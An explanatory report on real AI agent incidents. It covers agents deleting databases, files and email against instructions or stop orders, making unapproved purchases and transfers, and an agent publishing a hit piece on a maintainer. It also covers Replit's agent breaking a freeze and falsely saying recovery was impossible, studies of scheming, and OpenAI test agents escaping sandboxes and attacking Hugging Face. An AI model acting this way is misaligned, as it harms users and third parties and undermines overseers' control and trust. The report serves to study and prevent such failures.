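It deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform's infrastructure. Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the backups had disappeared with the database. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. Support staff replied in 40 minutes and found a copy on Amazon's side that he couldn't see. They made it available to him the following night, 24 hours after the deletion. The copy contained all the homework, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

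He had already been planning for a permanent loss. He thought he could find a workaround for the course then in progress, but the records of older courses would have been gone for good.

Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. The event still counts as a mishap because the agent proposed and ran the command, but the negligence rule in the Metaculus question might exclude an accident like this.

After the accident he tightened his agent's permissions, but he relied mainly on making the next deletion harder to trigger and easier to undo. In his blog post he wrote that agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He also turned on deletion protection, set up backups outside Terraform's control, and built a nightly job that restores the latest backup and checks that the database works. In the Rootly interview he said the real solution is to give an agent no path to production at all, but that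 for a one-person project he would keep development and production in the same AWS account.

### Smaller cases, from one desktop to 48,000 files

An early accident of this kind, in October 2024, damaged one computer. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had written a simple agent that let Claude run commands on his laptop. In a post that Neowin quotes, he says he asked it to connect to his desktop computer, whose network address he didn't know, then walked away and forgot about it. Ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop, logged in and upgraded its software, including the core of the operating system. It then edited the settings that control how the computer starts. Shlegeris was amused enough to let it continue, and the computer no longer started.

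He had asked the agent only to connect. But according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, the agent could log in without a password to an account with administrator rights, so nothing stopped it from doing more.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost part of her email while using OpenClaw, an agent that she ran on a Mac mini at home and controlled by text message. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison quoted, she explained that her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the session, and the instruction to wait was lost.

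According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept sending commands to delete old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The smaller figure seems more likely, because the most destructive command in the screenshot spared recent mail and anything on a list of messages to keep. That command also moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover it.

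Yue had been fairly careful, though she called it a "rookie mistake". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She had also tested the agent on minor work first, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do. The trial couldn't reveal this failure because the test inbox was too small to trigger the summary.

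On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds, the largest number of files in these cases. The claim also has the weakest source, a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and no company has published its own account, unlike in the Railway case.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option data and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk, in this case the developer's working files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted what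 it found there. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed to go.

Git couldn't restore thousands of the files either, because the deletion had removed their stored contents, although its list of file names survived. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and notes that Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

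### A study of 207 incidents and exploits

The cases above became known because they made good stories. For a broader sample, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

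They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. Their figures on harm combine the 207 incidents and exploits, so they include attacks that don't count as mishaps here.

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%. For example, agents replaced working code with placeholders or emptied files. Deletion made up 39% and leaks of secrets such as passwords 17%. News coverage makes deletion seem more common, probably because an empty database is easier to notice and describe than a file with the wrong contents. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, the user's other files or stored secrets.

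Among the reports where the researchers could tell whether the victim recovered, 40% described damage that couldn't be fully undone (23% total losses and 17% partial ones). Another 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair. These shares probably overstate how often an agent's mistake is permanent, because a developer who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to report it. Some of the permanent harm also didn't come from deletion, such as leaked passwords. But the study shows that the full recoveries of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club aren't typical of the accidents people report.

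### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the user wanted changed | What the agent damaged | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, October 2024 | nothing, only a connection | startup settings of a desktop computer | unknown |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | newly created duplicates | all live infrastructure, with its backups | the whole database, after 24 hours |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | nothing without approval | more than 200 emails | unknown |
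| PocketOS, April 2026 | something in a test copy | production database, with its visible backups | apparently all data, after about two days |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | about 7,300 files in a test folder | 48,218 working files and their history | not the history; the rest is unknown |

In most of these cases, the agent's action would have been reasonable on the right target. It was deleting duplicates or clearing a test folder, for example, but misunderstood what a name, a file or a pointer referred to. OpenAI found the same kind of error when it investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model would try to point the user's home folder setting to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex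 full access with no sandbox.

Claude models made similar errors that August. One mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another deleted a developer's 700 GB home folder while the developer was testing safeguards against deletion, according to the site's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~", the usual abbreviation for the home folder, and deleted the home folder instead.

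An agent that picks the wrong target can damage it only if it has access to it, and all these agents had access to far more than their jobs required. Crane's token was meant for changing domains but could also delete databases, and Shlegeris's agent had administrator rights when it only had to find a computer. Blocking individual commands doesn't reduce an agent's access very much. In 77 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that limits on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to the commands it ran directly. For example, if the harness blocks the agent from opening a file with its reading tool, the agent may still be able to print the file with an ordinary command.

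Speed made some of the accidents worse. The September deletion ran at about 470 files a second, and the PocketOS deletion was a single call, so nobody could have stepped in once either had started. Grigorev and Shlegeris, however, had time to stop their agents but saw no reason to. Grigorev read the agent's proposal before the command ran, and Shlegeris came back while his agent was still working.

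Whether the data was lost for good depended mostly on where the copies were. PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and the developer in September all kept copies that the same deletion could remove. The two companies got their data back because a cloud provider held another copy that their own credentials couldn't delete. Neither founder had arranged this or knew about it beforehand. The September developer's files were on his own computer, and no provider had another copy.

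Zhong and colleagues propose building that kind of protection into the computer. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. A system like this could have saved the 48,000 files, but it couldn't have undone the PocketOS deletion, because that happened on Railway's servers. YoloFS also controls which files an agent may read, however, and users can adjust those rules while the agent works. A rule restricting access to the file with Crane's token might have kept the agent from sending the command.

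## Have agents spent money or acted toward other people without permission?

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data because a cloud provider held another copy. Money can't be restored from a copy, so when an agent spends it, the owner gets it back only if the recipient returns it or a bank or cloud provider cancels the charge. Agents have also published things about other people or posted advice that nobody approved.

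### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released Operator, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, as he recounts in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He signed Operator in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them, but didn't think about the credit cards saved there.

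Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to another site, Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

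Operator should have asked for Fowler's approval before submitting the order, but it didn't. OpenAI told him it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so his case probably wasn't the only one. The company also said it would improve how the model detects ambiguous situations where it should ask. That suggests the safeguard depended on the model detecting that it needed approval, and that nothing on the payment side would stop the order if it didn't. OpenAI's other safeguard, handing control back to the user to enter payment details, didn't help because Instacart already had Fowler's card details.

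OpenAI kept the same approach in the agent it later built into ChatGPT. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, that agent asks for permission before a purchase, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. The stricter rule for transfers makes sense because they are usually harder to reverse than card payments.

### Tokens worth $441,000 on paper

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 worth of cryptocurrency to turn into $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash built the agent on OpenClaw, gave it an account on X, and focused more on its personality than on guardrails. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked it for help, often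 adding a sarcastic comment.

On 22 February a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (a little over $300 in the Solana network's currency) for treatment. The agent tried to send about that much in LOBSTAR, but sent all the LOBSTAR it had, about 52 million tokens.

Pash later published an explanation. An earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash kept the harness from saving the conversation. The new session still had the agent's personality files and long-term notes, but no record of the tokens that strangers had given it. To make the gift, the agent bought a small number of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. The transfer worked correctly, as the "destroy" command did at DataTalks.Club, but the agent was wrong about what it was sending.

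The user probably invented his story, but this still counts as a mishap because he asked for 4 SOL and didn't tell the agent to send more.

HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, puts the market value of the transfer at $441,788, or about 0.84 cents per token. That price reflects recent trades, most of them much smaller than this transfer, which was 5% of all the tokens. Anyone selling that many at once runs out of buyers at the listed price and has to accept lower and lower offers. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the market value. HodlFM reports that the sale cut the value of the entire LOBSTAR supply to about $600,000. At that price, the same tokens would have been worth $30,000.

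Other estimates of the transfer's value differ because the price moved so much. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, and SolanaFloor calculated that they would have been worth almost $550,000 after publicity pushed the price up. The $40,000 that somebody got for the tokens is the best measure of the loss, though even that may be too high because Pash had paid nothing for them. By the end of the weekend, trading fees and the new attention had reportedly raised the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000. Some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt, though Pash wrote that the mistake had cost real money.

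### Cloud bills

An agent can also spend money without buying anything, because cloud providers charge for computing time and for many of the requests a program sends. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A global financial company had an agent that investigated inconsistencies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value in a record, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more paid API calls with each attempt. In under an hour, it made over 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000 in total.

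The agent made more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. It also disrupted live business transactions, so the harm went beyond the bill. No attacker was involved. Churchill blames the lack of a limit that would have stopped the agent and called in a person. Ordinary software gets stuck in loops too, but each attempt usually costs very little. A simple limit on retries matters more when each attempt is this expensive.

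An owner may not notice an agent's spending in time to stop it. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports a smaller case from May 2026, in which someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on tiny servers. The agent rented five machines with 48 processors each, then created duplicates by repeatedly submitting the same setup. The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

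AWS has a budget tool, but it relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so a warning may arrive after the money is spent. At the accounting agent's rate, a full day of spending would total $1.2 million, about a thousandth of the billion-dollar threshold that forecasters use. AWS logs the start of a new machine within minutes, so an alert on that event would arrive much sooner. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, also recommends blocking expensive types of machine in advance. An agent limited to small machines can still waste money, but much more slowly.

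Attacks have tested the same billing systems more severely. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer in Australia whose exposed key let an attacker send more than 60,000 requests overnight, despite a $1,400 spending cap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. These were deliberate attacks, but an agent stuck in a loop could run up charges in much the same way.

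AWS eventually agreed to reduce the DN42 bill by 71%, to $1,894. The agent's owner concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". The hobbyists whose network the agent had been scanning banned it and decided that only real people could take part.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes a project accepts. Matplotlib was receiving so many poor contributions made with coding agents that it required a human who understood the code to be involved in each one. In February 2026, Shambaugh rejected a change from MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, under this rule.

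The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent searched his past contributions and personal information for signs of hypocrisy, and presented invented details as facts. In the post, the agent claimed that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised, but the original post stayed online.

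The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* reproduces their account. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to fix bugs in scientific software and told it to blog often about its work. When it reported comments from maintainers, they usually told it to respond without asking its operator first. They said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. Afterwards they told the agent to act more professionally and left it running for another six days.

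The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. Under the file's rules, the agent could do anything except leak private information or be obnoxious. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly often takes elaborate tricks. An agent with instructions to be combative, its own blog and nobody reading its drafts could easily produce such a post without any hidden goal. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, instead treats the attack as one of several signs that AI systems are turning against people.

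We can't be sure that the agent acted alone, and if its operator ordered the attack, it was deliberate harassment rather than a mishap. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted alone at 75%, with 20% for an operator who ordered or approved the post and 5% for a human pretending to be an agent. The activity ran continuously for 59 hours and included long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, which suggests that the agent acted alone. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody outside has seen logs of the instructions they gave.

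Shambaugh described the attack as "ineffectual", and he hasn't named a job or a sum of money that he lost. He worried that an AI system screening job applicants might find the post and repeat its accusations, where a person might ask him about them. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because it contained quotes fabricated by AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

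### An unapproved post at Meta

In March 2026 an in-house agent at Meta posted bad advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, the engineer had used the agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had asked on the forum.

Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* reports that an employee followed the agent's incorrect advice and gave other staff access to internal and user-related data they weren't authorised to see. The access lasted about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that "no user data was mishandled". It also pointed out that the agent had taken no technical action beyond posting the answer, and that changes a person made afterwards caused the exposure.

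A strict count of mishaps would exclude the exposure because the employee was acting on advice. The missing approval still mattered, because asking for it would have given the engineer a chance to catch the error before anyone relied on it. But the engineer might not have caught it if they didn't know the answer either.

### What limits the loss

| Case | Known loss | What could have limited it beforehand | What could undo it afterwards |
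|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs | $31.43 | a required approval, or a card with a low limit | a refund or a disputed card charge |
| Lobstar Wilde's tokens | about $40,000 | a maximum for each transfer | only the recipient sending them back |
| Accounting agent | about $50,000, plus disrupted transactions | a limit on calls or spending | a reduction by the provider |
| DN42 scan | $6,531.30, later $1,894 | a ban on large machines | AWS's reduction of the bill |
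| Matplotlib attack | no known sum | a person reading posts before publication | a correction, which may not reach every reader |
| Meta's forum post | no known sum; two hours of exposure | the engineer's approval | closing the access, but not what people had already seen |

Whether a payment can be reversed doesn't determine how large it can get. Nobody can cancel a completed transfer on Solana, but Lobstar Wilde couldn't send more than its wallet held, so keeping a small balance reliably caps spending. A cloud provider can forgive part of a bill, as AWS did, but until somebody notices, the total can keep growing well past what the owner meant to spend.

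Card payments are safer in both respects, since cards have limits and customers can dispute charges. But a dispute might not succeed if the customer had signed the agent in to the shop. The shop would see a normal order from Fowler's account, and it did deliver the eggs. For a $31 purchase this hardly matters, but an agent with the same access could order something much more expensive.

Reputational harm isn't capped by an account balance, and no provider can reverse it. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh. A sandbox limits harm to other people only if it limits what the agent can send or publish.

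An approval step could have helped with most of these cases. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents as tests and found that five current models caused no harm when the user had to confirm their actions. But the software has to enforce that step, since Operator was also supposed to ask and did not. The user also has to be willing to refuse, and the person running MJ Rathbun had told it not to ask.

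## Do agents report truthfully what they did?

Geoffrey Fowler learned about the egg purchase from his credit card app, and Operator's report understated the price by $11.75. People who let an agent work alone depend on such reports, because checking every command afterwards would use up much of the time they saved. But the model writes a report the same way it writes any other text, and the report can describe work that never happened. The best-known example is the Replit accident of July 2025, in which the agent's false statements attracted almost as much attention as the deletion.

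### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. He was testing whether he could build a commercial app by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. He used Replit's agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. At first he loved it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he said he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days and wasn't even angry about it.

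On the eighth day, before the deletion, he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a test of the code. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. In SaaStr's account, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and it ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the order was only text in the conversation. The development version of the app used the same database as the live one, which Lemkin hadn't expected.

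The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore it. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. He went back to using Replit, and the next day the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

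The lasting harm was small, since the data was recovered and the project was nine days old. The Stack thought "production" overstated what the project was, and noted that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without them, it's hard to tell whether the agent deceived him or was mistaken.

### Four explanations for a false report

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
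|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed harm | The agent caused damage, but nothing it read afterwards revealed it | A log in which every command appears to succeed |
| Wrong guess | The agent lacked a fact and stated a guess as if it knew | No source for the claim in the session, and a correct answer once the agent has the missing fact |
| Contradicted report | The agent had the truth in front of it and wrote something else | A command or result that contradicts the report and was still in the text sent to the model |
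| Deliberate concealment | The agent acted to keep the user from finding out | Steps that only make sense as hiding something, such as editing a log |

Unnoticed harm seems to be the most common of these. Zhong and colleagues studied reports of file damage. Where they could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and the researchers classed 11% as lying.

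The agent's claim to Lemkin that a rollback was impossible looks mostly like a wrong guess. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, and Replit has since given it access. If missing information was the cause, that should largely fix the problem, but better documentation would not stop an agent that wanted to hide a backup. The agent also claimed that it had destroyed all versions, but that claim was about its own actions and could be checked against the log of its commands.

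*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a collection of cases from X, includes a clearer contradiction. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files to disk when they existed only in the text of the session. The user twice asked it to confirm this, and it did so both times. The files disappeared when the harness summarised the session to save space.

A log could show whether the model ever ran a command to save those files. But a harness may keep a complete record while sending the model only a summary. If the summary left out a failed command, the agent's report will conflict with the full log even though the agent no longer had that information. An investigator therefore needs the exact text the model received.

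Deliberate concealment is the hardest to establish. In the same collection, Google's Gemini used stored personal information to mention a user's past work with a programming tool. When the user asked where the information came from, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to hide the source, and it then claimed to have made a logical inference. This is better evidence than most because the model wrote the plan before the answer. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produces a model's output.

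In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched it, deleted files in the process, and later said that the user had written the message. Claude may have forged the permission, or it may have lost track of who wrote what in a long session. The harness's own labels for who wrote each message would help show which happened.

Someone with the whole session, not just a screenshot from social media, could also rerun it many times from just before the false statement, with one thing changed. If adding the manual makes the false statement disappear, the agent was probably guessing. If the agent reports failures accurately when they don't matter, but not when an honest report would end its task, concealment becomes much more likely.

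### What a confession is worth

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the Replit agent confessed when Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and listed the instructions it had broken. Asked to score the damage, it answered 95 out of 100. It later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

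When an agent is asked why it ran a command, it generates a reply that fits the session so far, including the question. The model has no separate record of why it chose the command. It can reread the commands, but so can a person with the log. In this case, the question already contained the main accusations, so the agent's agreement adds little evidence. "Panicked" is a common word in human apologies, and nothing else in the published record suggests that the model was in a state resembling panic.

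The confession also exaggerated the damage. Fortune quotes the agent as writing that it had destroyed "months of work", but the project was nine days old. The agent's claim that it had destroyed all versions was also exaggerated. We usually give weight to a person's admission of fault because people seldom invent faults that will harm them. A model has no job or reputation to lose by accepting blame, so its admissions are no more reliable than its denials.

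Only part of the PocketOS agent's confession is easy to verify. Investigators can use a log to find out whether the agent failed to check the volume before deleting it, but the agent's claim that it guessed is much harder to confirm. A confession can help investigators decide where to look in the log, but they still need the log for evidence.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience study

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for examples of *scheming* in ordinary use. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Most evidence of it had come from experiments, and critics had argued that some of those experiments encouraged the behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study.

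The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included words suggesting deception or shock, and had either an image or a link to a shared conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them as clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and was told to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

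Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6's scores and the experts' combined ratings. This agreement is respectable for such a subjective task, but the sample is small, and the model's scores are based only on what each post contains.

About three quarters of the incidents scored 5. The researchers gave this score when scheming looked more plausible than a mundane explanation but the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Only one incident, MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9.

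Many of the examples involve invented work. One AI presented trading results, with exact dates and profits, from tests it had never run. Another was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, xAI's chatbot Grok described nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers for a user's edits to its encyclopedia.

Not all of the study's 698 incidents involve deception, because it counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes acting against a user's wishes without hiding anything. It lists the DataTalks.Club deletion, although Grigorev's agent openly proposed the command and he let it run. Some examples also depend on confessions. The researchers treat one AI's design advice as possible power-seeking because it later admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. They warn about relying on written reasoning as evidence, but an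 admission made afterwards, in reply to an accusation, deserves even more caution.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI doesn't easily explain the rise. Wider use of agents could. OpenClaw and several stronger models came out during those five months, and if five times as many people ran agents, we would expect roughly five times as many incidents even if the agents behaved the same. Users may also have become better at recognising and documenting incidents. The researchers acknowledge these possibilities and don't claim to have measured how often agents scheme, which would require knowing how many sessions passed without an incident.

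The rise also doesn't seem to have continued steadily. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the centre's observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's total. If the counting method stayed the same, July had only about as many incidents as the study's final month, and June had about half as many. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for the year by late August, mostly from software developers.

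These counts include only incidents that someone noticed, considered worth sharing and posted on X. Many employees can't post transcripts from work, so the researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher. But dramatic screenshots attract attention even if they are fake or leave out the prompt that caused the behaviour. The method also misses deceptions that users never discover, which are the most worrying cases.

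### How a false report makes the harm worse

Lemkin's data was recoverable the whole time, but he believed the agent when it said it wasn't. SaaStr wrote that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, and according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, it delayed the recovery. Replit's introductory guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

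A false assurance that all is well can do more damage, because the owner has no reason to look for a backup until it is too late. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the past seven days. Suppose the invented bakery from earlier has the same seven-day limit, and its agent scrambles the delivery addresses on a Monday but reports that all tests passed. Restoring the database to its state before the error also removes everything customers have added since. If the owner notices on Tuesday, the bakery loses one day of new orders. By Sunday it loses six days of orders, and by the following Tuesday no clean version is left.

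The user whose files Claude never saved lost them for a similar reason. The files still existed in the session when the user asked about them, so an accurate answer would have left time to save them.

Owners can avoid much of this by checking the agent's important claims with another source, such as the file listing, the bank statement, the provider's manual or, in Grigorev's case, the provider's support staff.

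## What happened when AI companies' own agents entered outside systems?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems but didn't know whose it was. The intruder turned out to be hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing. The event counts as a mishap because no person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, even though it looked like a deliberate break-in to the people who had to stop it.

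### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

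About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the tests lacked the system prompts and automatic reviews that customers' agents have. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running them on these tests.

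On 8 July the agents got past the barriers, reached the internet and set up a message board on an internal OpenAI server. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in began on 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of connected servers).

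According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production system for processing datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its messaging platform. They also copied private test data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account, and placed some private data in public datasets. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but the change never became part of the product.

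Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the break-in to law enforcement. It didn't say how much this cost. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but those models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. OpenAI had removed such filters from the attacking agents.

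The attack affected OpenAI's own research systems, where agents gained administrator access to a cluster on 19 July. OpenAI says it didn't affect customers' data or the company's products. The agents also took over someone's application on the cloud service Modal and stored files in a stranger's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name. Neither service appears to have suffered a wider breach.

### Signs that OpenAI missed

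The agents had used a message board before the one in July. During a training run on 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access.

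On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The person on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the board or understand its importance. The alert of 27 June shows that other people in the company knew about the board, but the information seems not to have reached anyone who would act on it.

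Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, in response to the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet without permission.

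### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI names four patterns behind the attack: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

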